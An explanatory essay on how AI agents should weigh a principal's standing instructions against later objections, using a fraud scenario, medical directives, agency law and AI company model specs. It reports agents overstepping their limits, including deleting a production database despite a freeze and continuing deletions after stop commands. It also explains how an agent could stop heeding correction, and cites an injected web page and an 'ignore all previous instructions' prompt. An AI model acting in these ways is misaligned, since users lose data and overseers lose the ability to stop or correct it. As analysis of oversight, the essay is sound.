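# When an AI Agent Should Honor a Principal's Earlier Instructions over Present Objections

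## What is the conflict between an earlier instruction and a present objection?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as paying bills, sorting mail, editing files or booking appointments, often with nobody watching each step. The person it acts for, and whose instructions it follows, is its principal. Some of those instructions are standing instructions, which apply beyond the task at hand until the principal changes them or they expire. Eventually, somebody will protest against what a standing instruction requires. If they protest when the agent is about to act or is already acting, their protest is a present objection. Doctors and lawyers know this problem from the care of patients who left instructions and can no longer decide for themselves.

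Suppose Ruth, who is 72, lets an AI agent handle her payments. She tells it to refuse any transfer above $5,000 to a new payee, "even if I later tell you otherwise". A year later, the agent receives four objections. In the first, Ruth is clear-headed and wants to buy a car from a dealer she has never paid before. In the second, she is frightened and on the phone with a stranger, who tells her that her savings will vanish unless she moves them within the hour. The third comes from her son, who writes that she made the rule in an anxious month and would no longer want it. The fourth comes from a builder, who writes that he finished her porch in the spring and that she still owes him $8,000.

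The rule requires the agent to refuse each time. If the agent always followed it, Ruth would lose the car and the builder would go unpaid, but if it always followed the newest message, it would send her savings to the stranger.

Agents have already broken earlier instructions they should have followed and ignored present objections they should have obeyed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. In July 2025, a company founder had put Replit's coding agent under an explicit freeze and repeatedly told it to change nothing, but it deleted his production database. In another incident, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, begin to delete her Gmail inbox. She sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent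 continued until she reached her computer and killed the process. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. The collection draws on press reports, so it can't be used to estimate how often either error happens.

### Four kinds of objector

In the car purchase, the objector is the principal, and she has capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it has to be made. Nobody doubts that the money is hers or that she may buy a car with it. The only obstacle is her own clause from a year ago, in which she told the agent to disregard exactly this message.

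The phone call comes from the same principal, perhaps in the same words, but she may not be able to weigh what she is doing at that moment. Capacity varies by decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a person who can no longer make very complex medical decisions but still decides well about everyday matters. Ruth might be able to choose a restaurant while the stranger is on the line but unable to judge his story. The agent may see only a line of text, and "Send it, I know what I said last year" reads the same whether she is thinking clearly at her kitchen table or being defrauded.

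The son is not the principal. He claims that Ruth would want something other than what she wrote. He may well be right, since sons often know such things, but he may also be wrong or hope to borrow the money. Ruth has given him no role in her finances.

The builder complains that Ruth's precaution is costing him money, but he makes no claim about her wishes. He is an affected party, someone who is not the principal but bears the effects of what the agent does. Wang and colleagues record a small case of the same type. An agent testing what it could do in a booking system removed another member from a waitlist, then reported that it could not restore the place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user.

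Each AI developer decides who counts as a principal. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its model Claude to behave, defines the principals as Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. Anybody else in the conversation is a non-principal. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information, not as commands. It should still care about the wellbeing of non-principals. Emails from the son and the builder would both fall under this rule, though they want to be heard for quite different reasons.

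### Objections, revisions, expiries and misunderstandings

A new message can clash with an earlier instruction in three ways that look like objections but aren't. An agent that confuses these with objections will make mistakes before it reaches any hard question.

A revision changes the instruction itself. Suppose that, with no payment pending, Ruth tells the agent to raise the limit to $20,000 from now on. She is setting a new rule for later occasions, not objecting to something the agent is about to do. When she asks for the car payment, she may want an exception for the dealer and no other change to the rule. Her original wording doesn't distinguish between these requests, because "even if I later tell you otherwise" could cover a plea for one exception or any future change to the rule.

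An instruction can expire without anyone sending a message. If Ruth had made her rule "until the sale of the house goes through", it would lapse on the day of the sale, and a payment the next morning would not break it. Instructions for agents sometimes include such end dates. In OpenClaw's user guide *Standing orders*, a sample instruction has the owner review every social media post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. Cases are harder when the reason for an instruction no longer applies but nobody specified when it would end. Wang and colleagues describe permissions that remained in effect after the conditions behind them had changed. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

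A misunderstanding is a disagreement about what the instruction covers. Suppose Ruth paid the builder a deposit last winter. Then he is arguably not a "new payee", in which case an agent that refuses to pay him has misread the rule, and paying him would not override it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) examines this problem through the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Instructions are nearly always open to interpretation, and the agent may read them from a different standpoint than the principal. Even when the wording is clear, the agent has to decide what it requires at the moment of acting. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. The agent had mistaken a request for information for an order to buy; the journalist had not changed his mind.

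The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A misunderstanding calls for rereading the rule more carefully or asking Ruth, and an expiry calls for checking the date. With a revision, the agent has to determine who may change the rule and how. The agent faces a true conflict only when the rule is in force and covers the payment, and somebody still objects.

### The same conflict in medicine

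According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is a rough consensus in medical ethics that physicians must ultimately defer to a patient's own decisions about her care as long as she has capacity. When she lacks it, a surrogate has to decide for her. She may have prepared for this with an advance directive, in which a person with capacity gives instructions for her treatment after she loses it. Some directives only name the surrogate. Others, usually called living wills, give instructions about the treatment itself, such as not to prolong her life in a persistent vegetative state. Pope (2012), writing about American law, observes that most people neither write a living will nor appoint a surrogate, which commonly leaves the decision to someone the patient never chose.

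A living will resembles Ruth's rule. A person with a clear head writes it for a time when she expects to judge less well, and she cannot foresee everything about that time. Courts and legislatures first developed living wills for patients who had lost consciousness and could not object, but a patient with dementia still can. The encyclopedia describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and writes that she does not want her life prolonged if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Years later, she has the disease and no longer holds that conviction. She likes gardening and music, and everything about her present life seems to favor continuing it. The people caring for her face a conflict between her written instruction and what she now seems to want.

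*Precedent autonomy* is the authority that a person's earlier competent decision has over her treatment after she has lost capacity. It applies when she made that decision in anticipation of circumstances like the present ones. There is a long-standing dispute over whether it survives a deep change in the person.

*Substituted judgment* is the standard that tells a surrogate to decide as the patient would have decided with capacity. The surrogate works from her past choices and values and tries to reconstruct her answer, even where the surrogate would choose differently. (How often surrogates get it right is another matter.)

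Under the *best-interests standard*, a surrogate must choose what is best for the patient. Courts have usually applied it generically, mainly because they turn to it when they know little about the particular patient. They ask what a reasonable person would want and consider comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of function. But the standard itself also allows a more personal reading.

The orthodox view puts these in a fixed order:

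1. If there is an advance directive that addresses the treatment, the surrogate follows it.
2. If there is none, she applies substituted judgment, using what she knows of the patient's earlier decisions and values.
3. If she cannot do that either, because the information is missing or because the patient never had capacity, she falls back on best interests.

This order is based on the principle that respect for a person's own choices outranks other people's views of what is good for her, and should still do so when she can no longer choose. The directive comes first because it is the closest thing to her own decision.

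The order applies only once a patient has lost capacity, so it has no bearing on the car in Ruth's case. A doctor with a clear-headed patient would ask the patient. Ruth's instruction is a self-binding directive, meaning that it tells others to follow it even if she later objects. It goes further than an ordinary living will because she may be fully competent when she objects. The frightened phone call is closer to the medical cases, but her fright may pass in twenty minutes, whereas dementia does not go away. The son is offering something like substituted judgment, although Ruth left an explicit instruction and can still speak for herself. None of the three steps covers someone in the builder's position, since they all concern only the patient.

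*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explored AI agents that would represent people's wishes in advance care planning. One participant liked the idea of a "buddy" that would change with her, since her priorities at 60 would differ from her present ones. But she also worried about an agent that kept learning, and still preferred the stability of a fixed legal document.

### What an AI agent is, and where it keeps its instructions

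The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. Wang and colleagues define it as an AI system that perceives its environment, reasons about it with some autonomy and acts toward goals its user has specified. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses working criteria instead of choosing a definition. A system qualifies if it can make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue high-level goals over several steps, change things in the world through software tools, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. The index documents 30 such products: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

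*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that an owner is a principal because she keeps the authority to revoke or override the goals she has given. A self-driving car still counts as "delegated" if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. In her last clause, Ruth gives up, or tries to give up, part of that authority.

A language model does not retain last year's conversation. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that each session begins with a fresh context window, the text the model can work from at one time. For her rule to last, it must be stored somewhere, usually in one of four places, and loaded again.

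The *system prompt* is text that the company running a product, called the operator, places before the conversation. Operators mainly communicate with Claude this way, and Anthropic notes that they often don't follow the conversation live. If Ruth's bank supplied her agent, it might have put its own transfer limit in the system prompt, and she might never see it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a ranking that gives every instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the one with the higher level. This ranking settles conflicts between different sources, so it does not settle a conflict between Ruth's two messages, which come from the same source.

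*Instruction files* are plain text documents, with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a person writes and the agent reads when it starts work. According to *Memorix* (2026), a study of agent memory, they hold style rules, working conventions and safety boundaries. Several files can apply at once. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists separate ones for the whole organization, one user, a shared project and one user's private notes on that project. Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. It also says that Claude treats these files as context, not as enforced configuration. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, the user needs a separate mechanism in the surrounding software. If such a mechanism set a hard limit on Ruth's account, her agent would have nothing to decide, whereas it can choose whether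 to follow an instruction in a file or in the chat.

*Memory* consists of notes that the agent writes for itself. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, distinguishes memory from instructions the user wrote. Two of the agents it examines, Cline and Gemini CLI, can also write their own lasting instructions. A default template for agents, reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), includes the line "You wake up fresh each session" and points the agent to daily notes and a long-term memory file. Through such notes, an exception can become a rule without anyone deciding that it should. If the agent pays the car dealer and then notes that Ruth approves large purchases, next month it will find a recorded preference that she never stated.

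*Scheduled tasks* start the agent at a set time or when some event occurs. OpenClaw's guide separates the standing order, which defines what the agent may do, from the automation, which defines when it does it. In one of its samples, a finance program, any single item above $500 triggers an immediate alert to the owner. This is similar to Ruth's rule, except that hers refuses instead of alerting. The guide warns users not to assume that the agent will remember spoken instructions, and advises them to have the scheduled job refer to the standing order instead of copying it. If Ruth changes the figure in the file but forgets the copy in the prompt of a monthly payment job, the agent will get the old rule on the first of the month, quite possibly with nobody there to object.

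## Why does a later instruction usually replace an earlier one?

If Ruth changes the figure in her payment rule, the agent should use the new figure. Few people would dispute that, provided she has capacity and made the change herself, but it is harder to explain why. Most of the reasons that come to mind show only that later instructions tend to be better than earlier ones, so they don't explain why the agent should follow a later instruction that is worse.

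Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, encountered this problem in his work on CAST, a proposal to build agents whose only goal is *corrigibility*, the disposition to let a principal correct, redirect or stop them. A corrigible agent has to respect what its principal said yesterday, or it could never carry out a standing instruction. But if she contradicts that instruction today, the agent should follow the new one. Harms left open the question of why the later instruction takes priority.

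A trivial case is enough to test the answers. Ruth tells her agent on Monday to buy apples every week, then tells it on Tuesday to buy oranges instead. She is clear-headed on both days. The agent should buy oranges.

### What Tuesday has that Monday lacks

An agent can't serve only the present principal, because every instruction takes time to arrive and be carried out. When Ruth asks for oranges, her request is already in the past by the time the agent places the order, so an agent that listened only to the present Ruth would never buy them. And if all it cared about on Tuesday was Tuesday's Ruth, it would have a reason to stop itself from switching its loyalty to Wednesday's.

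So past commands carry some authority, and we need to find a difference between Ruth on Monday and Ruth on Tuesday that explains why her Tuesday instruction takes priority. There are four obvious candidates.

The argument that a later instruction replaces an earlier one because only the present principal exists depends on a disputed view about time. Some philosophers, called B-theorists, hold that past moments are as real as the present one, and it would be strange if an agent had to refute them before following Ruth's later order for oranges. The argument would also cancel instructions that nobody has replaced. If a person has to exist now for her commands to count, Ruth's Monday order for apples would have lapsed by Tuesday morning, before she mentioned oranges.

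People usually know more later, but this doesn't fully explain why a later instruction replaces an earlier one. Ruth may have heard on Tuesday that oranges were on sale. But a student may have forgotten by August some of what she knew in May, and her agent still shouldn't disregard the instructions she gives over the summer. The same argument would also favor a principal's future instructions over her present ones. Ruth will probably know more next week, yet an agent that refused today's request because she might think better of it by then would be useless to her.

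*The present principal knows about the earlier command.* This claim is narrower and better. On Tuesday, Ruth can remember that she asked for apples and why, but on Monday she could only guess what she might say next. The advantage runs in one direction only, so it doesn't give authority to her future instructions. But the agent should still buy oranges even if by Tuesday she has forgotten why she wanted apples, or that she asked for them at all, though it might mention the apples first.

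*The present principal can answer questions.* Monday's Ruth can still communicate with the agent through a note, but she had to write it in advance. The agent may have a question she didn't foresee, and some questions can't be settled by any note. For example, if the agent doubts that Ruth wrote the note, adding a line to confirm that she did won't help, because the agent can doubt that line too. The Ruth who is present can answer the agent's questions and correct any misunderstanding.

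This last candidate doesn't explain why past commands have any authority, so it can't be the whole answer. But unlike the others, it reflects the fact that only the person who is there now can notice that the agent is making a mistake and tell it to stop.

### Why the agent shouldn't guess what she really wants

Another approach sounds reasonable but leads to an agent that Ruth can't correct. It gives later commands no automatic priority and treats every command as evidence of her true preference. The agent should act on its best estimate of that preference, so it should normally follow Tuesday's message because that is the most recent evidence.

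Suppose Ruth's requests match her true preference nine times out of ten. In the first week, the agent has no idea whether she prefers apples or oranges. She asks for oranges, the odds become 9 to 1 in favor of oranges, and the agent buys oranges. After three years of watching her eat, it puts the odds at 99 to 1 that she prefers apples. She asks for oranges again. Her request still shifts the odds by a factor of nine, but that only brings them down to 11 to 1 in favor of apples, so the agent buys apples.

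If the agent understands Ruth accurately, it will usually be right to set aside a later instruction that it thinks is a mistake. But if it misunderstands her, she can't correct it by giving it instructions, because it weighs whatever she says against the same misunderstanding. Repeating herself may not help much either, since an agent that thinks she has made a mistake can expect her to make it again.

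Alignment researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An agent that defers to its principal only to learn from her will defer less as it has less to learn. In the limit, it has taken in all the evidence it can get and has already allowed for the chance that she will protest. When she does, it learns nothing new and carries on. It may also conclude that listening to her is an inefficient way to find out what she wants and, in the extreme case, that it would learn more by dissecting her brain.

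The same difficulty appears in a milder form when nobody objects. When the agent buys apples on Monday evening, it is safer to treat Ruth's instruction as in force until she changes it or it expires. If the agent instead bought them because it presumed from her silence that she still wants them, every standing instruction would become a prediction of what she wants, which the agent could revise without her.

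The agent seems to serve Ruth as a whole person, not a series of momentary Ruths, and people ordinarily talk about working for someone in this way. But the agent could still reply that Ruth may want oranges at 1:37 on Tuesday afternoon without wanting them as a whole person, and it would then be estimating what she wants again.

An agent has to guess to some extent at what an instruction means, and developers try to limit how far that guessing goes. Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it the user's way. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) likewise tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction but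 never to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, when a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest how to approach the colleague but must not message him on its own initiative.

Ruth's three years of shopping lists can help the agent decide how many oranges to buy and whether she would like the seedless kind, but they don't justify buying apples instead.

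### Five rules for ranking commands

If no single feature of the present explains its priority, it helps to compare the results of different rules. An agent that receives commands over time needs a rule for combining them, and there are at least five candidates.

| Rule | Which command prevails | Fruit after Tuesday's message | Can Ruth correct the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The newer one | Oranges | Yes, at once |
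| Past-favoring | The one from a favored time in the past | Apples, if the favored time is Monday | Only if the favored time moves forward |
| Delayed | The newer one, after a waiting period | Apples at first, then oranges | Yes, after the wait |
| Time-neutral | Neither, since all commands count equally | A tie | Yes, but with more effort every time |
| Reverse | The older one | Apples | No |

The *reverse* agent ranks each instruction above every later one. This is plainly unacceptable, because Ruth can fill in gaps that she left on Monday but can never take anything back.

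A *time-neutral* agent gives each command the same weight regardless of age, as if it were counting votes. This looks fairer, but because old commands never lose weight, the agent's course becomes harder to change the longer someone uses it. Suppose Ruth can't decide which fruit she wants, so she has the agent ask her every day for a year before it buys any. On each of the first 364 days, she says apples. On the last day, the price of apples rises sharply and she says oranges. The count is now 364 to 1, and she would have to ask for oranges another 364 times before they took the lead.

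How much control Ruth has over a *past-favoring* agent depends on how it picks the favored time. If it always gives most weight to what she said a week ago, her order for oranges will prevail next Tuesday. The delay is inconvenient, but she is still in control. If it always favors one particular Monday, she is in the same position as with the reverse agent on everything she settled that day. She couldn't even shut the agent down unless she had arranged for it that Monday. The length of the delay also matters, since an agent that looked back 100 billion years would technically respond to corrections, but not in anyone's lifetime.

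A *delayed* agent follows the newest command after a pause. This is hard to object to in principle, because sound takes time to travel and software takes time to run, so every agent has some delay. An agent that deliberately waited one more millisecond would behave just like one that didn't. But if the pause keeps getting longer, at some point Ruth no longer controls the agent, and the idea of corrigibility doesn't specify where that point is.

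The comparison suggests that corrigibility requires the principal to keep the ability to correct the agent, but doesn't require the agent to favor the present for its own sake. When two of her commands conflict, the later one must prevail soon enough to be of use to her, though not necessarily at once.

Someone who favors earlier instructions could reply that this argument assumes its conclusion. Buying apples takes power away from Tuesday's Ruth, but buying oranges takes it away from Monday's, so why should the agent side with Tuesday's? I think the best response is to compare how each rule treats her over her whole time with the agent. Under the standard rule, Monday's Ruth could overrule anything Sunday's Ruth had ordered, and Tuesday's Ruth can now overrule her. Under the reverse rule, only the first Ruth to speak on a subject ever has any power over it. The time-neutral rule treats them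 all alike, but it gives each new Ruth a smaller share of the power than the one before.

That response supports the standard rule without ruling out a modest delay. Whether a delay is modest depends on what can happen during it. Nobody is harmed if oranges arrive a week late. For the Meta director whose agent was deleting her emails, even the time it took to reach her computer was too long. Waiting a day before any increase in Ruth's transfer limit would inconvenience her little, and most frightened phone calls would be over by then. But if the agent waited a day to obey the word "stop", she could lose everything in her account.

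### The legal maxim that a later law repeals an earlier one

Legislatures also pass laws that contradict earlier ones. Under the old legal maxim *lex posterior derogat priori*, the later law repeals the earlier one.

Age is not the reason a later law replaces an earlier one. Apart from a few archaic statutes, laws keep their full authority until somebody changes them, and a fifty-year-old ban on murder binds people as firmly as a new one. The same should hold for standing instructions. Ruth's $5,000 limit has as much force after a year as it had on the first day, and the agent shouldn't relax it just because it is old. A later instruction replaces it only if the two conflict.

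One common justification for the maxim is that lawmakers presumably know what the law says, so if they pass something inconsistent with it, they presumably mean to replace it. This improves on the argument from Ruth's memory because lawmakers only need to know that the old law exists, not recall why their predecessors passed it. Another justification is that the current legislature's views should prevail over those of earlier ones. This nearly restates the maxim, although it at least emphasizes who holds the authority now.

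The philosopher Peter Suber has questioned whether such arguments explain enough. He asks why we read the newer statute as amending the older one rather than the reverse. If the legislature's intent is the reason, the argument relies on the idea that recent laws are the latest expression of the people's will. If the reason is that statutes are by nature instruments for changing statutes, that is true of old statutes too. It doesn't explain why only the newer statute can repeal the other by implication, or why a legislature finds it so hard to protect a statute against later ones.

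Suber's objection shows that neither the maxim nor the priority of Ruth's later instructions can rest on the nature of commands alone. Both also need a justification based on the person or body that issues the commands. A parliament that couldn't undo its own past acts would soon have little left to decide, and a principal who couldn't undo her past instructions would be in much the same position with her agent. Whether either may give up that power, as Ruth tries to do with "even if I later tell you otherwise", is a separate question.

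The comparison with legislation makes an AI agent's task look easier than it is in one way. A legislature changes the law through a formal procedure that leaves a public record, so there is seldom any doubt about which text came later or who adopted it. Ruth's agent may have only a line in a chat window as evidence that an instruction has changed and who changed it.

### What developers tell their models about order in time

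Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, which includes the standard rule, a model should follow all applicable instructions, and an instruction stops applying once a later message at the same level of authority contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, for instance by changing the subject. If the model can't tell whether the user has moved on, it should lean toward assuming that the earlier context still matters, using common sense and cues such as the time between messages.

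These two provisions come close to the position that the fruit example supports. Ruth's newer instruction replaces her earlier one if the two conflict, but the earlier one stays in force if she merely talks about something else for a while.

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the revision as built around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The part on that value includes an updated chain of command (OpenAI's ranking of instructions) and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the two versions and finds them similar in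 philosophy and practice, so OpenAI is unlikely to have reversed the priority of later instructions over earlier ones.

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes another principle in the revision, that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. This is nearly what Harms meant by corrigibility. The guidance on memory could make a model less willing to accept correction if the model applied it carelessly. The more a model remembers about Ruth, the better it can interpret her, but the more material it also has for concluding that she doesn't mean what she says.

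An earlier instruction sometimes overrides later ones, usually because it comes from a higher level of authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a math tutor to give hints, not solutions, and a student then tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints because developers outrank users. The developer's instruction would prevail even if it had come second. Anthropic likewise lets operators prevent users from changing certain behaviors, such as the language Claude replies in.

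Other early instructions settle how the agent should understand what comes later. Suppose that Ruth is practicing for a quiz and tells her agent not to reveal any answers until she has tried three times. After one attempt, she begs for the answer. She set up the game so that the agent would hold out against this kind of message, so withholding the answer doesn't favor the past over the present, even though her newest message, taken literally, would end the game. She can still stop whenever she likes by saying that she no longer wants to play. A real conflict arises only if she says this and the agent still refuses to give her the answer.

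OpenAI gives agents another kind of early instruction, called a scope of autonomy. Before an agent starts a long task, it and the user agree on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must check back. For a business trip to London, for example, the agent proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline before booking anything. It must then stay within the scope even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest, so if the only decent hotel brings the total to $4,300, the agent must ask. Every scope must also include a timer that stops the agent until the user confirms a new scope. The user remains free to change the agreement that binds the agent.

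Whether a change must be explicit depends on what is changing. OpenAI distinguishes between defaults that a model may drop based on a hint, such as tone, and defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, such as truthfulness and objectivity, to keep the important ones from drifting unnoticed. The same reasoning applies well to Ruth's transfer limit, even though it is her own instruction and not one of OpenAI's defaults. If she grumbles that the limit is a nuisance, that shouldn't be enough to remove it.

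A later instruction can also prevail without anyone intending it, because the model no longer has the earlier one. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts it down, favoring the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know what has been dropped. The agent will then act as though the user had withdrawn the lost instruction, even though she never did.

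### Asking for more caution and asking for less

So far, the direction of the change hasn't mattered, because apples and oranges are equally harmless. But Ruth might tell her agent to lower the limit to $1,000 or to raise it to $20,000, and the second instruction intuitively seems to deserve more scrutiny.

Anthropic likewise wants Claude to be more careful with instructions to unlock behavior it would not show by default than with instructions to behave more conservatively. Suppose an operator's system prompt allows Claude to curse, but a passage in the user's message, supposedly from the operator, tells it not to. Claude can't verify who wrote the passage, but it can comply because it would stop cursing if the user asked. If instead the system prompt prohibited cursing and the unverified passage allowed it, Claude should trust the passage no more than it would trust the user.

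The asymmetry in this example comes from doubt about who is speaking. When a request would be acceptable from anyone who might have sent it, the agent doesn't need to find out who did. But a request to lift a limit is acceptable only from someone entitled to lift it, so it matters who sent it.

OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion by considering the harm a mistake could do. When a model can't tell where an instruction came from, or suspects that the user has made a mistake, OpenAI wants it to ask before doing anything that could be harmful. In one example, a user sends the model to a company web page for new security procedures. Along with ordinary advice, the page includes instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The model should point these out and ask for confirmation. An instruction to turn two-factor authentication on would be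 much less worrying.

Requests to stop are the clearest case. If Anthropic itself wants to pause Claude or have it stop an action, Anthropic asks Claude to comply and to voice any disagreement instead of resisting. Anthropic reasons that doing nothing is rarely harmful and that the ability to stop Claude is an important safety mechanism. OpenAI's rules on scope require an agent that hands work to other agents to make sure that they also respect later changes, including requests to stop.

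A request for more caution can still do harm, though rarely. A forged message telling Ruth's agent to make no payments at all could cause her to lose an insurance policy. Stopping halfway through a job can leave things worse than finishing it or never starting, which is why OpenAI tells models to plan for a sudden stop before they take irreversible steps, for example by making backups. Anthropic also insists that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Asking which mistake would be easier to undo is a better test than asking which instruction is more cautious. This test usually favors the stricter instruction, because the agent can send a wrongly delayed transfer the next day, but Ruth may never recover money sent by mistake.

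None of this gives the agent a reason to overrule Ruth when she is clear-headed and the agent knows she is the one writing. OpenAI ranks instructions at the same level by time, not strictness, and Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life. When Ruth asks to pay the car dealer, the asymmetry justifies asking her to confirm that she sent the message and remembers the limit. Once she has confirmed both, the only remaining reason not to pay is the last clause of her own instruction.

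## When does the law let a principal withdraw an agent's authority?

If Ruth employed a human bookkeeper, the law of agency would determine the legal effect of her last clause. In the United States, this law is mostly judge-made and varies somewhat from state to state. Courts often rely on the American Law Institute's summary of it, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Under the *Restatement*, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that she wants another, the agent, to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent agrees. The agent must then act loyally for her benefit and comply with all her lawful instructions.

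### An old instruction as evidence of a present wish

An agent can commit the principal to a purchase or a contract if he has *actual authority*. He has it if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to act that way, and his belief accords with what she has communicated to him. So what Ruth said in January matters in June because it is usually the best evidence of what she wants in June.

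The agent's reasonable belief can cover things the principal never spelled out. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant whose boss tells him at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. He picks a $150 courier over services that cost $100 and $75. The boss said nothing about couriers or prices, but the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive one, because the job was urgent and a reasonable person could think the boss would accept the cost.

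The same test can also end an agent's authority. Suppose Ruth tells her bookkeeper to order heating oil for her house every November. He does so with full authority for two years, though she never mentions it again. In the third year she sells the house in September and forgets to cancel the oil. The bookkeeper knows about the sale because he paid the movers. He has no authority to order the oil that November, because he can't reasonably believe that she wants to heat a house she no longer owns. Under the Restatement, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If he hadn't known about the sale, his belief that she wanted the oil would still have been reasonable, and she would have had to pay for it.

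When Ruth hasn't given an instruction, the bookkeeper may infer what she wants, but his inference has to rest on what she has told him. He can't start buying shares for her because he has worked out that she would benefit. When she does give him a lawful instruction, he must follow it even if he suspects that it doesn't reflect her settled preferences, unlike the agent that treated her request for oranges as mere evidence and bought apples.

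### The power to revoke and the right to revoke

A principal can revoke her agent's authority at any time by telling him so, and the revocation takes effect when he has notice of it. Under the Restatement, she can revoke "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, so even if she promised never to revoke, she still has the *power* to do so. But she may have given up the *right*, in which case revoking is a breach of contract and she may owe damages. If Ruth promises a real estate agent six months to sell her house and dismisses him after two, he can no longer sell it, but he may be able to sue her for the lost commission.

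This arrangement makes sense because an agent's acts count as the principal's own. If a dismissed agent could carry on, he could sign contracts in the name of a principal who rejects them. Money can compensate the agent for a lost commission much more easily than it can compensate the principal for unwanted contracts.

Revoking an AI agent's authority usually leaves no lost commission to compensate. Ruth keeps the power to revoke even though she said "even if I later tell you otherwise," and she owes the software no damages. Her words were not a bargain with it, because she received nothing in return and it loses nothing if she changes her mind.

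Only some of her later messages would be revocations. If she tells the bookkeeper to stop making payments, she is withdrawing authority, and no earlier clause can prevent it. If she asks him to pay the car dealer, she is granting authority she had withheld, and his authority depends on whether he reasonably believes she wants the payment made. Her clause still gives him a reason to check, because she warned him in it that a message like this might not express what she wants. With the dealer, a short conversation would settle the question. With the stranger on the phone, loyalty requires the bookkeeper to tell her that this looks like fraud. If she has capacity and still insists, agency law gives him no ground for holding her to what she said last year. He could resign, since an agent may also give up his authority at any time, but then she might send the money herself.

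A principal who withdraws an agent's authority may also need to tell the people the agent deals with. They can often rely on his *apparent authority*, which exists when they reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that he may act for her. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If Ruth's bookkeeper has ordered plants from the same nursery for years and she dismisses him without telling the nursery, she may have to pay for his next order.

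A revocation can also be legally effective and still fail in practice. If the Meta director's stop commands reached the agent that was deleting her emails, then under these rules its authority ended at that point and every later deletion was unauthorized, but the emails were still gone. The law of agency doesn't solve the technical problem of making software obey a revocation.

### Powers that protect someone else

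There are some powers a principal can't take back. The classic American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823). By the Court's account, Lewis Rousmanier borrowed $1,450 from Hunt in January 1820 and another $700 in March. As security, he gave Hunt two powers of attorney authorizing him to sell Rousmanier's shares in two ships. Rousmanier had offered a mortgage, but the lawyer they consulted preferred powers of attorney because they wouldn't require changing the ships' papers. Rousmanier died insolvent in May, having repaid only $200. When the ships came home, Hunt tried to sell the shares, but the administrators of the estate forbade it.

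Chief Justice John Marshall began with the general rule that an agent's authority depends on the principal's will, so it ends when the principal withdraws it. But a principal who has received something of value for a promise not to revoke must keep that promise. Since Hunt had lent money in return for the two powers, Rousmanier had no way to cancel them while he lived. They ended when he died, because Hunt had to sign any sale in Rousmanier's name, and a sale cannot be made in the name of a dead man. The powers would have survived only if Hunt had held an interest in the ships themselves, which would have let him sell in his own name, but he had only a claim on the proceeds.

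The modern rule is more favorable to lenders. The American Law Institute calls such an arrangement a *power given as security*. It must be meant to protect the holder or a third person, either by protecting a title to property or by securing a duty that the creator owes apart from the agency. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the creator can't revoke it, and it survives her loss of capacity. It also survives her death if the duty it secures does. Since a debt normally remains as a claim against the debtor's estate, Hunt would probably win today.

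This exception doesn't cover Ruth's clause, because the clause protects only Ruth. It doesn't help the builder either. She owes him $8,000 and he can sue her for it, but a debt alone gives him no authority over her agent. Things would be different if they had agreed, when she hired him, that her agent would set aside the $8,000 as his security and release it once the porch passed inspection. If she objected after the inspection, she would be trying to take back something he had already earned, and the agent would have a good reason to follow the earlier instruction.

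### Incapacity and death

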